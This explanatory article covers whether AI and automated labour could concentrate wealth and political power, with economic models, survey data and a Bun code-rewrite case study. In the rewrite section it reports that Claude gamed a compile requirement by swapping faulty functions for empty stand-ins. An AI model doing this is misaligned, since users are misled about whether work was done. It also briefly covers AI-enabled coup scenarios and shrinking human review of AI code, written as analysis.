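# Capital, automated labour and political power: how AI capability could become concentrated, and when that is dangerous

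## What is claimed about capital, automated labour and power?

Artificial intelligence (AI) could change who holds power by changing what money can do. Businesses, armies and governments depend on human work, so anyone who wants something large done has to pay, persuade or command many people, who can refuse. Several economists and AI researchers expect AI systems and robots to take over more of this work. The owners of the machines would then need other people less, and everyone else would have less to bargain with. In the most pessimistic versions of the argument, a handful of people who control the most capable AI end up with power that nobody can check. Some critics doubt that machines will ever do nearly all paid work, while others expect this but see no reason why democracy has to fail because of it.

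### Terms

Labour is human effort, mental or physical, that produces something of value. Capital is everything else that production uses, such as factories, data centres and software, together with the money that can pay for it. "Money" means only the means of payment. L Rudolf L (2024) uses "capital" in much this way in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, and later added a note to the essay because many readers had taken the word to mean money alone. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do.

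Automated labour is work done by AI systems or robots, which an owner buys or rents as capital instead of hiring people. A firm that replaces its translator with a subscription to a translation program has swapped labour for capital, even if it spends the same amount each year. Full automation is the hypothetical state in which machines do practically every paid task better or more cheaply than people. These machines need compute, which is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. A frontier developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is a company or state project that builds the most capable models of its time.

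Political power is the ability to determine collective decisions and have them enforced. A transport minister has it by legal right. Train drivers also have some, because they can stop the trains. This kind of power is called leverage, meaning anything a group can withhold or threaten (work, taxes, military service, votes, disorder) to make rulers take account of it.

Wealth, AI capability and political power are often held by different people. Suppose a wealthy heir wants to build a hotel on a meadow, and a planning officer of modest means refuses him a permit. He can pay lawyers to appeal, but he can't issue the permit himself, and her authority to refuse it doesn't depend on wealth. Her neighbour, an engineer at a frontier developer, works with an unreleased model that might draft a better appeal than the heir's lawyers, and much faster, but the engineer has no right to lend it. Shareholders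 own the model, executives decide how to train it and who may use it, and the engineer loses access if they cancel her login. Concentrated AI capability can therefore mean that few people own the most capable AI, that few direct it, or that few have access to it. The argument about power depends on how easily wealth, AI capability or political power can be turned into one of the others, such as the heir's money into a permit or an executive's control of a model into control of a government.

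### The chain and its history

The argument consists of four claims.

1. Capital comes to substitute for labour, as AI systems and robots take over more and more of the tasks for which people now earn wages.
2. Money then buys results more directly, because its owner can pay for machines to do what once required finding and keeping the right people.
3. People without capital lose leverage over employers and governments that no longer need their work.
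4. Control of the most capable AI by a few people can end in authoritarian rule or in catastrophe.

Versions of the political half of the argument appeared before chatbots made AI widely discussed. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, wrote mainly about poor countries that depend on exporting products made with cheap labour. They also argued that industrialisation had begun an "Age of Labor", which gave workers better pay and unprecedented political power, and that labour-saving technology, which reduces firms' demand for labour at current wages, might reduce both. Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, published later that same month, February 2021, addressed democracy directly. He argued that if industrialisation helped democracy to spread, automation could undo that help by making labour less valuable and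 giving elites less reason to share power.

L Rudolf L brought money into the argument with an essay published on 28 December 2024. He argued that after AGI, money would buy results better than ever, while most people would lose their main source of leverage. He was responding to a common claim among people who expect AGI, that money will stop mattering once it arrives. A reworked version of the essay became a chapter of *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a longer series that compares governments that live on AI revenue with governments that live on oil. Drago and Laine expect automation to spread through organisations from the bottom up and, if nobody intervenes, to leave most of humanity disempowered, but they reject the view that this is inevitable.

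Also in April 2025, Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It describes how a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company could seize the state using AI systems in place of human supporters, with markets playing almost no part. In December 2025, Trammell and Patel argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that capital accumulation used to limit its own effect on inequality, because extra machines are of little use without extra workers, and that full automation would remove this limit. The question about democracy has also reached academic conferences, where von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, describes modern democracy as the product of an unusual set of conditions that may not last.

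### How far each claim depends on the others

A reader can reject one of these claims and still accept the others, because the claims depend on each other less than their order suggests.

Substitution is the first claim and doesn't depend on the others, but authors assume very different degrees of it. L Rudolf L assumes that human work has only trivial market value for the vast majority of tasks people are now paid to do. Substitution can be much more limited than that. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that a job is a bundle of tasks: a doctor makes a diagnosis and also explains it to the patient, and a truck driver also fills orders and unloads. A machine may take over one task and leave the others. Some inventions, like the microscope, make human attention more productive. Wages can rise along with automation as long as some necessary work still requires people.

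Machines could also replace labour completely without a dire political result. Owners of capital may gain from innovations to which they contributed nothing, and Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that a government could tax these windfalls with little or no damage to the economy and compensate the losers. Everyone within a country could then be better off, but whole nations could still be worse off because nobody has the authority to arrange such payments between countries. Korinek and Stiglitz do not think extensive replacement of labour is improbable, and they argue that even a 10 percent chance would justify preparing for it.

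For money to buy results more directly, AI only has to replace people in the work the buyer wants done. Someone who can rent an excellent automated chemist can run a drug programme whether or not nurses and plumbers keep their jobs. The claim could therefore come true well before full automation. The effects might be large, because the hard part of turning money into results today is often finding able people and winning them over. But the AI has to be for sale. L Rudolf L supposes that anyone with enough money for the chips will get the AI equivalent of a star researcher, while Forethought worries that a few executives or officials will keep the strongest systems to themselves. If developers sell their best models, wealth decides who can get things done, but if they withhold them, even a billionaire outside the company can't buy access. A developer could do some of each, selling last year's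 model and keeping this year's, but the claim that wealth will rule and the claim that AI executives will rule are still different predictions.

A strike works when the employer cannot replace the strikers. Workers lose this leverage once machines can do their jobs, even if money becomes no better at buying anything else. For people to lose their leverage over the state, the replacement has to be very broad. It must include the army and the civil service, and the government must be able to function without taxes on wages. L Rudolf L notes that a government today has to listen if an important industry goes on strike or part of the military threatens a coup.

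Even then people would keep some means of pressure. Drago and Laine give two reasons why states and companies look after ordinary people: people bring in taxes or profits, and they affect a ruler's hold on power, through votes or the threat of revolt. Automation removes most of the first reason, but votes do not depend on having a job, and they still count as long as officials and soldiers honour the result. Trammell and Patel cite Garfinkel's argument but do not accept that democracy must weaken as labour loses value. They write that power may also consist in being "sufficient for destruction", and that the capacity to do damage could stay widespread after the capacity to do useful work has lost its market value. This is an uncomfortable basis for a constitution, because the threat must be large enough to win people a say in the laws but too small to cause a global catastrophe. They say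 only that "some imagination" should make such a system possible.

Workers can also lose leverage with no AI involved. Korinek and Stiglitz observed in 2021 that the American minimum wage was worth less, after inflation, than sixty years earlier. They also attributed part of the fall in labour's share of American income to weaker bargaining power, which they traced to changes in labour law, unionisation and trade. So a decline in workers' influence is not by itself evidence that machines have replaced them.

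The claim about authoritarian rule depends least on the other three. Even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, and Forethought asks what happens when AI can replace enough of them. AI could replace enough soldiers while most civilians still had jobs, and the person giving the orders would not need to be rich. The analysis assumes AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025, able to outperform top human experts at tasks such as weapons design and cyber attack. Forethought acknowledged broad disagreement about whether and when such systems will exist, and said that many researchers and industry leaders found five or ten years plausible. Some of the dangers it describes, such as robot soldiers loyal to one commander, would also require a government to deploy the systems. The analysis makes no strong assumptions about how many leading AI projects there are, whether the country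 is a democracy, or whether developers succeed in making AI pursue the goals they intend.

The economic claims do not lead to tyranny by themselves. The best case L Rudolf L can see is a world like a richer and more unequal Norway, where income from AI reaches everyone, and people without capital live well but can no longer change much beyond their own circle. His worse case is a permanent aristocracy descended from whoever held capital at the time of the transition. The worst is human extinction, perhaps gradual, as institutions come to benefit more from spending on AI than on people. Even the best case could involve lock-in, a distribution of power that its holders can keep for a very long time because the usual sources of change have gone. Someone concerned only about poverty might accept this, but L Rudolf L objects because ambition would become pointless.

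### How much work AI does in 2026

Full automation is still hypothetical, but some work is already automated, and surveys from 2026 give an idea of how much. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call the use of generative AI at work in the United States "widespread but shallow" because workers use it in many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half do. In the eurozone, 44 percent of employed people in a European Central Bank survey used AI at work at least weekly in August, and about 18 percent used it daily, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses*. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) puts daily use for work below 10 percent, as Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026) reports, but it surveyed adults in 62 countries,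 not just employed people in rich ones. Effects on employment look small so far. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69 percent of the executives' firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to cut jobs at their firms by 0.7 percent over the next three. The law firm Littler surveyed nearly 500 executives, lawyers and personnel managers across Europe, and 28 percent reported staff cuts linked to AI, up from 13 percent in 2025, according to the same Hürriyet Daily News article. That figure includes cuts employers made because of what they expect AI to do, so it overstates how much work AI has already taken over.

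## What keeps money from buying results, and would automated labour change that?

Anyone with enough money can buy a factory, but a buyer who wants a better rocket or the proof of a famous conjecture has to find somebody able to produce it and persuade that person to try. L Rudolf L argues that outstanding work is therefore harder to buy than equipment, and that automated labour would remove most of the difficulty.

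### Why outstanding work is hard to buy

Talent is hard to judge. A buyer who knows little chemistry can't easily tell a brilliant chemist from one who merely talks well. Talent is also scarce, and buyers who can't assess it make it scarcer by insisting on credentials. Many of the most talented people want something other than money. A mathematician who loves elegant proofs may turn down a job at a bank, and L Rudolf L suspects that a founder with deep convictions would make a poor employee anyway.

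AI changes this mainly because a developer can copy it. One system that works like a star researcher can become thousands, so that talent would no longer be scarce. Copying also helps buyers judge quality. What users learn about a model applies to every copy, while what an employer learns about a candidate helps to fill only one post, so a buyer of AI with no expertise can rely on other people's experience. L Rudolf L concedes, though, that AI systems are hard to test and that buyers may still misjudge which is best. He expects prices to fall as copies compete with one another, and AI eventually to do better work than any human employee. Vocation would also stop being an obstacle, because developers train AI systems to do what customers ask, within the limits of their safety training.

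Some of these premises are more certain than others. Software can certainly run in many copies, but the copies needn't be cheap. A system that occupied a large data centre for a month to match one chemist would still be expensive. A buyer who replaces workers with AI also no longer has to deal with the workers' preferences, but faces the developer's rules about what the model will refuse. The argument depends mostly on the assumption that AI will match the best people, since a thousand copies of a mediocre chemist may never have the idea that one brilliant chemist has. Until AI reaches that level, it may even make people harder to judge, because it lets weak applicants hand in competent-looking work.

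### Rockets and aeroplanes

L Rudolf L's main example of money failing to buy results is Blue Origin, the rocket company that Jeff Bezos founded in 2000, when he had $4.7 billion. SpaceX started two years later and was far ahead by the time of the essay, although the companies were similar in size, with 13,000 employees at SpaceX and 11,000 at Blue Origin. L Rudolf L describes SpaceX as comparatively poor and attributes its lead to its intense culture and exceptional people.

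Critics dispute that SpaceX was short of money, since it had investors, development contracts and income from sales, while Blue Origin relied on Bezos. The source of the money may matter as much as the amount, because customers can stop paying when a company misses its deadlines, while a patient owner can keep funding it. SpaceX's lead could come from pressure to deliver, better early decisions about what to build, or talent, and comparing the two companies can't separate these causes. Blue Origin hired nearly as many people as SpaceX. If it got less out of them, then the difficulty of organising people, as well as finding them, limited what its money could achieve.

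His older example is Samuel Langley, whose well-funded attempt to build an aeroplane lost to the Wright brothers, who owned a bicycle shop. The Wrights spent years learning to control gliders before they added an engine. Langley put much of his effort into power, and his engineer built a far stronger engine than theirs. Langley had hired talented people but directed them at the wrong problem. More engineers following the same instructions wouldn't have helped, and neither would AI engineers, unless they had noticed the mistake and he had listened.

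Both examples were also chosen because the supposedly poorer side won, so they can't show how often it does. The Intelligence Curse leaves out the rockets and aeroplanes but keeps the essay's example of investors who pay very high prices for a share in a small start-up. This is better evidence that capable people are scarce relative to money. Yet a large company can still buy the result, late and at a high price, by buying the start-up after the team has proved itself.

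### What a wage doesn't buy

After being hired, the right person can still do the minimum, pass secrets to a competitor, refuse an instruction or resign at a bad moment. That limits what money can do even where talent is plentiful, though L Rudolf L says less about this problem.

Economists call part of the problem incomplete contracts, meaning that no contract can list everything the employer would like done. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, give the example of a café manager who could put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. The franchise can't write that effort into her contract, but she has more reason to make it if she owns the café, because she keeps some of the benefit even if she falls out with the franchise. So the franchise has to give up some control to get her best work.

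An AI worker doesn't need a share in the café. It won't resign, and its operator can record every step it takes, which would matter even more with soldiers and officials than with café managers. But a firm that rents a model usually sends its work through another company's computers, and that company can bring back some of the old risks by raising the price or withdrawing the service. AI workers also cut corners, as a large software project showed in May 2026.

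### A million lines of code in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs software written in JavaScript. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner, Bun's creator, used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. Programmers working in Zig have to release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes. Rust catches many such mistakes before the program runs.

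Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried the method on three files. He then ran up to 64 copies of Claude at a time. One copy wrote a piece of code, two others looked for faults in it and a fourth corrected them. The writing took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, but nothing worked yet. Most of the remaining time went to fixing about 16,000 errors that prevented the code from compiling, and then to fixing failed tests. Eleven days after the start, the new version passed all of Bun's existing tests, and Sumner adopted it as the main version.

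Sumner puts the cost of the model use up to that point at about $165,000, at the prices Anthropic charges customers. He thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the job by hand. Comparing the costs requires further assumptions, which are not Sumner's: an engineer costs the employer $250,000 a year and works 230 days, Sumner worked on all eleven days, and the comparison leaves out anyone else's time.

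| | With AI | By hand (Sumner's estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 1 | 3 |
| Time | 11 days | about 1 year |
| Engineers' working days | 11 | 690 |
| Cost of engineers | about $12,000 | $750,000 |
| Cost of model use | about $165,000 | none |
| Total | about $177,000 | $750,000 |

On these figures, AI did the job about 33 times faster and for slightly less than a quarter of the cost. The assumed salary hardly matters, since AI is cheaper whenever an engineer costs more than about $56,000 a year. If Sumner overestimated the human team's work by a factor of two, AI still costs less than half as much. Repairs could make a larger difference. If three engineers did nothing but repairs for the eight weeks between the adoption of the new code and Sumner's article, that would add about $130,000 and bring AI's total to $307,000, before any further model use.

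The estimate for the human team is Sumner's guess, and he isn't neutral, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him. The programmer Willison (2026) remarked that Anthropic's employees don't have to pay for their model use. The new version also broke 19 things that had worked before, all of which Bun's team has since repaired. But Sumner reports that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on the new version since a release of 17 June, and Willison found a matching version number in his own copy.

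The case gives the talent argument some support, but it is rather unusual. Sumner writes that his team would never have spent a year on the translation, so AI made possible work that ordinary hiring would not have. However, the result was exceptionally easy to judge, because the old program defined what the new one should do and the tests made more than a million automatic checks on each operating system. Sumner had also written the original Bun himself. Someone with $165,000 and no knowledge of the program would have needed to find a person like him and get access to the model, a version of Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic had not yet released.

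Claude cut corners when Sumner asked for code that compiled. It replaced some of the faulty functions with empty stand-ins, which compile but do nothing. Sumner added a rule for the copies that checked the work, and a few hours later the problem had stopped. He only had to edit one set of instructions, whereas a manager with 64 careless employees would have had to persuade each of them.

### The next bottleneck

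When one kind of work becomes cheap, something else limits the result. Critics of L Rudolf L expect value to move to whatever remains scarce, such as energy, permits, data, customers' trust or physical testing. He has replied that chip factories and power stations are themselves capital, so their importance confirms that capital will matter. This is right about things an owner can build or buy, but it doesn't help a company that needs five years of results from patients, or a permit that an honest official won't sell. The reply also treats the owners of capital as one group. Ice-cream vans and rare-earth refineries are both capital, but only the refinery's owner might be able to delay chip production.

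In software, researchers can see how much a bottleneck can matter because they can follow the work from the first line of code to the finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, which kept most hidden AI users out of the comparison. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work unattended, saved changes to their code 180 percent more often. They worked on 50 percent more projects but published only 30 percent more releases, the packaged versions meant for users.

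The losses along the way fit a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. What matters in it is the elasticity of substitution, a number that says how easily one input can replace another. It is zero when production needs the two in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and it grows as they become interchangeable. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that follows. Take a single stage in which both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight (the weights are chosen only for illustration). Its output is

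(½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is the work AI supplies, H is human effort, and the exponent −3 equals 1 − 1/0.25. Doubling A raises output by 21 percent. Raising A without limit adds no more than 26 percent, because the people at the next stage can only deal with so much.

A buyer can respond by automating the next stage as well. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that did this. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests, within twelve months. A pull request is a batch of changes that a programmer submits for checking before it becomes part of the product. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. It compares how each developer's output changed after they began to use AI with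 how output changed over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

Average output rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month, or 2.09 times. The main estimate of AI's own contribution is 1.46 times, but the exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. In a simpler calculation that averages over early and late use, adopting AI raised output by 42 percent. Two stricter methods put that average at 14 and 18 percent. Neither result was statistically significant by the usual test, though He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with practice. Padding doesn't seem to explain the increase, since the typical pull request became larger and new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. The study did not measure the value of the extra code.

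Human checking could not keep up, as the number of pull requests tripled while the number of people checking them rose by half. The share that any human looked at fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received an automated check rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Human comments also became rarer. The rate of reversed changes stayed flat, so there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality, though this measure would miss faults that take longer to appear. The firm had given its staff unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, and He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

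Human checking has held up better elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public projects at 224 organisations that develop AI. Someone other than the code's author formally reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those that did show signs of it. But the gap disappeared after adjusting for who contributed the code, so some of the missing review may reflect the habits of particular contributors.

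Even a finished product needs users. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new products has risen since the middle of 2025, but their total use in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four marketplaces. The extra products may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. Either way, a buyer who wants to reach an audience gains much less than one who only needs working code. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, where an audience matters less.

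### When rivals rent the same AI

Suppose a large landlord and a tenants' association are fighting in court. Today the landlord can afford better lawyers. If both sides can rent an excellent automated lawyer for a few hundred dollars, the tenants gain more than the landlord, who already had good lawyers. The same money then buys better legal work than before, as L Rudolf L predicts, but the richer side's advantage has shrunk.

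The landlord could then pay for a thousand drafts instead of ten, or for a stronger model. How much this helps depends on the task. A thousandth draft would barely improve a letter, but a drug company that can test a thousand times as many molecules may well find one that its rivals miss. So a larger budget remains an advantage to the extent that more AI work improves the result, unless a developer withholds its best model from every buyer.

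In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb expects wide access to AI to spread power. He notes that one person using AI matched a team without it in an innovation contest, and that personal computers and the internet quickly became cheap and common. He sees no particular reason why very capable AI should spread less, provided that several models compete and regulation allows open ones. This is a fair answer to the idea that AI must favour the rich, but developers and governments can change the conditions it depends on.

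Large companies have moved faster than smaller ones so far. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), reports that 40 percent of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22 percent. The consultancy collected 1,719 responses from 97 nations online in May and June, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. The answers are self-reported and don't show how well the agents worked.

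Profits have been slower to respond. In the same survey, 37 percent reported that AI had some effect on earnings, the same share as the year before, according to ITPro's *McKinsey says AI is finally paying off for enterprises*. That share includes companies with any effect, however small, so the effects could have grown without changing it. Earnings are also a poor measure of results if competitors have the same tools. A firm that halves the cost of its software may have to cut its prices when its rivals do the same, which passes the benefit to its customers.

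### Knowledge that stays local

Rich buyers can still order the wrong thing if they lack the knowledge to choose well. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people who often can't put it into words. A shopkeeper, for example, knows which supplier is reliable this week and what regular customers want. An investor who wants to run five hundred shops from one office faces the same difficulty, and automated staff won't help much if only the shopkeepers have this knowledge.

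Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think that AI weakens this objection. Sales records, sensors and recorded conversations can capture much of what only the person on the spot used to know, and AI can analyse far more of it than any head office staff. They consider AI able to do all the mental work people do, and ask when central ownership would produce more than local ownership. If knowledge can't leave the local manager, she should own the shop, since ownership gives her the stronger reason to invest effort. Once the knowledge can move, the answer depends on two numbers. One, λ, is how many times more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters directs the shops together. The other, α, is the share of the value of her effort that she could realise without headquarters. Central ownership is certain to do better in the model if

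λ > 1 + 3α.

If joint direction doubles the value of her effort, λ is 2. If she could realise a fifth of that value alone, the right-hand side is 1.6 and the owner should centralise. If she could realise half, the right-hand side is 2.5 and the condition fails, although centralising might still be worthwhile for other reasons.

The result depends on how much knowledge AI can capture. *Would AI-enabled communism work?*, a 2023 Khaleej Times column by the economist Daron Acemoglu, recalls Hayek's point that some knowledge by its nature "cannot enter into statistics". More computing power wouldn't help, because that knowledge would never reach the computer. For example, sales figures can show that peppermint sold badly in June, but they may not show that the regular customer was in hospital and will be back in July.

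Knowledge can also move in the opposite direction, from headquarters to local owners. Goldfarb points out that a franchise's headquarters has its own know-how, in marketing and supply for instance, while much of the local work already follows a manual. A restaurant owner who can rent that know-how as software might forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. AI would then make her more independent, and the investor with five hundred shops would have less to offer her.

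## Would full automation keep concentrating wealth?

If people live on what they own, the gap between large and small owners may widen by itself. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013) that it usually does. Rich people save a larger part of their income and earn higher returns on their savings, so without strong redistribution their share of wealth grows from one generation to the next, until a war or an heir who overspends sets it back. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about a future with full automation. Both judgements depend on how easily capital can replace labour.

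### The arithmetic of the capital share

National income goes partly to workers, as wages, and partly to owners of capital, as profits, interest and rent. These parts are the labour share and the capital share. To work out what happens to them as capital accumulates, economists often use a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

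Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much capital matters in production, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. The symbol ρ only keeps the formula short. (At σ = 1 the formula breaks down, and economists use its limit, K^a × L^(1−a).)

In a competitive market a machine earns its owner what it adds to output, and a worker's wage is what the worker adds. One more unit of capital adds a(Y/K)^(1−ρ), and one more unit of labour adds (1 − a)(Y/L)^(1−ρ). Multiplying these by K and L gives total capital income and total wages. Y cancels when one is divided by the other:

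capital income ÷ wages = [a/(1 − a)] × (K/L)^ρ.

More capital per worker lowers this ratio when σ is below 1, because ρ is then negative, and raises it when σ is above 1.

Suppose the capital share is one third, so that capital income is half as large as wages, and capital per worker then rises tenfold. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the ratio of capital income to wages falls from 1/2 to 1/20, so the capital share falls to 1/21, or about 5 percent. If σ is 2, ρ is 1/2 and the ratio is multiplied by the square root of ten, reaching 1.58, so the capital share rises to about 61 percent.

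| σ | Capital share | Output | Wage per worker | Total capital income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | × 1.43 | × 2.04 | × 0.20 |
| 1 | 33% | × 2.15 | × 2.15 | × 2.15 |
| 2 | 61% | × 2.96 | × 1.72 | × 5.44 |
| infinite (perfect substitutes) | 83% | × 4 | × 1 | × 10 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the owners have ten times the capital but earn a fifth of what they did before. At an elasticity of 2, workers lose almost half their share of income even though the wage rises by 72 percent. Much of the argument about automation confuses a falling labour share with a falling wage.

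### Why accumulation used to correct itself

Trammell and Patel illustrate a low elasticity with a desert in which a few people own all the oases. One owner who digs a new well earns more. If they all dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls by a larger percentage than the quantity rises, so the owners end up poorer while everyone else gets cheap water. The same applies to hammers as long as each one needs a worker to swing it. Rich families could keep accumulating capital without taking an ever larger share of national income, because their saving pushed returns down and wages up. Concentrated ownership alone doesn't produce much income inequality. Two firms grow 60 to 80 percent of America's carrots, but this hardly affects anyone's place in the income distribution.

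The evidence that capital did not easily replace labour in the past is fairly strong. Trammell and Patel cite a review by Knoblach and colleagues, which covered 2,419 estimates of the elasticity from 77 studies. It found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Among countries at the technological frontier, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which makes sense if labour was the scarce input. If machines could already have replaced workers, better technology should have made growth accelerate, but the leading economies have grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries.

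Piketty's evidence for a high elasticity came from Britain and France, where both the capital stock relative to output and capital's share of income were low in the middle of the twentieth century. With a low elasticity, scarce capital should have earned a larger share. But the economist Matthew Rognlie argued that the capital stock and the capital share did move in opposite directions, once one corrects for depreciation and relative prices and leaves out housing.

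None of this settles what happens next, because these estimates measure how well looms, lorries and spreadsheets replaced people, and all of those needed people to run them. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) writes production after AGI as

Y = A × F(K, L + M),

where A is the level of technology, F is a production function and K is traditional equipment. M stands for the machines, both computers and robots, that do what workers do. The plus sign means that robots can hold the extra hammers. Owners can build more of K and M together, so the return on capital no longer has to fall for want of hands. Suppose that L + M earns two thirds of income, as labour roughly does now, and that machines come to do nine times as much work as people. Workers then receive a tenth of two thirds, less than 7 percent of income. If traditional equipment has grown in step, their wage is the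 same as before.

### How fortunes would pull apart

When nearly all income comes from capital, people's wealth depends on what they start with, how much they reinvest and what return they get. Suppose two people with equal fortunes live on their investments and earn 20 percent a year, with no taxes. One reinvests 80 percent of her income, so her fortune grows by 16 percent a year. The other reinvests 40 percent, so his grows by 8 percent. The ratio of her wealth to his rises by a factor of 1.16/1.08 each year, so it doubles about every ten years. After fifty years she is more than 35 times as rich as he is. His fortune still doubles every nine years, but his share of their combined wealth shrinks toward zero. At a return of 5 percent, the ratio would take about 36 years to double if they reinvested the same shares of their income, so wealth concentrates much faster in an economy that grows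 quickly.

Unequal returns also concentrate wealth. Trammell and Patel expect large investors to keep earning more, partly because many of the fastest-growing firms are private and closed to small savers. The share of American corporate capital in private firms rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. They attribute the rise mainly to the growing importance of technology that outsiders can't easily value. Trammell has since sounded less worried. In a conversation recorded in June 2026 with Patel and Alex Imas, who directs AGI economics at Google DeepMind, he expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public before long and guessed that ordinary people will find it easier to invest in the whole economy. The argument doesn't depend on unequal returns, since different saving rates are enough to concentrate wealth.

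Wealth is already distributed more unequally than income. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But people own different mixes of assets. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and the poorer half hold about half of their wealth in housing, which isn't used to build or run robots. For shares in listed companies, Trammell and Patel estimate a coefficient well over 0.9. These figures are rough, and the 0.75 for wealth replaced an earlier 0.83 after the report behind the older figure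 went offline, but the argument doesn't depend on precise figures.

Newcomers would also find it harder to catch up. Today a founder can become richer than the heirs who finance her company, but if AI systems start the companies, the gain goes to whoever owns the systems. Poor countries would face a similar problem. Over roughly the past 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported machines and methods could make their many workers more productive. Korinek and Stiglitz pointed out that this advantage disappears once machines replace the workers. Trammell and Patel infer that income per person would then stay roughly proportional to the capital each country started with. Oil or minerals could help a few countries, but natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

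Heirs could still squander their fortunes. Imas argued in the June conversation that most rich people accumulate wealth to be admired, and then spend it or build libraries with it. Trammell replied that a few exceptions are enough, because whoever never stops saving eventually owns most of the wealth. The arithmetic is right, but the process can take a long time. Someone who begins with a thousandth of another person's fortune, and gains on it at the rate in the example above, needs almost a century to catch up. A family or trust would have to keep saving throughout and avoid war, confiscation and bad investments. Trusts that forbid heirs to spend quickly make this easier, and Trammell and Patel expect more of them.

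### A shrinking share of a larger income

A labour share near zero sounds like destitution. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives it together with higher total wages. Restrepo is an economist at Yale who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic. In his model, compute can do any kind of work if there is enough of it, and the supply of compute keeps growing. Some work is a bottleneck, which means that the economy can't keep growing unless this work expands too or becomes infinitely valuable. Energy production and logistics are likely examples. Other work, perhaps hospitality or crafts, is supplementary, and the economy can grow without more of it. Restrepo proves that machines eventually do all kinds of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

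Y = A(Q + H),

where Q is the total supply of compute, H is the compute it would take to reproduce everyone's work, and A is output per unit of compute. A worker earns the value of the compute that her work saves. With a constant population, H stays fixed while Q grows, so the labour share, H/(Q + H), falls toward zero.

It could take a while for machines to earn half of all income. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and that of a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On those figures, eight billion brains have between 80,000 and 8 million times the capacity of all computers, and computing capacity would have to double 16 to 23 times before machines earned half of all income. Comparisons between brains and chips are very uncertain, though, and machines would reach that point sooner if AI systems needed less computing than a brain to do the same job.

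In the model, total wages can't fall below their old level because people could always go back to the old way of producing. If some workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before, they would produce as much as they used to. A competitive economy allocates work efficiently, so workers who stay outside the zone must add at least that much to output. This protects workers as a group, but a translator whose skill suddenly becomes cheap to reproduce can still lose most of her income. Restrepo accepts that the labour share vanishes and that most income goes to the owners of compute, but he denies that workers as a whole become poorer.

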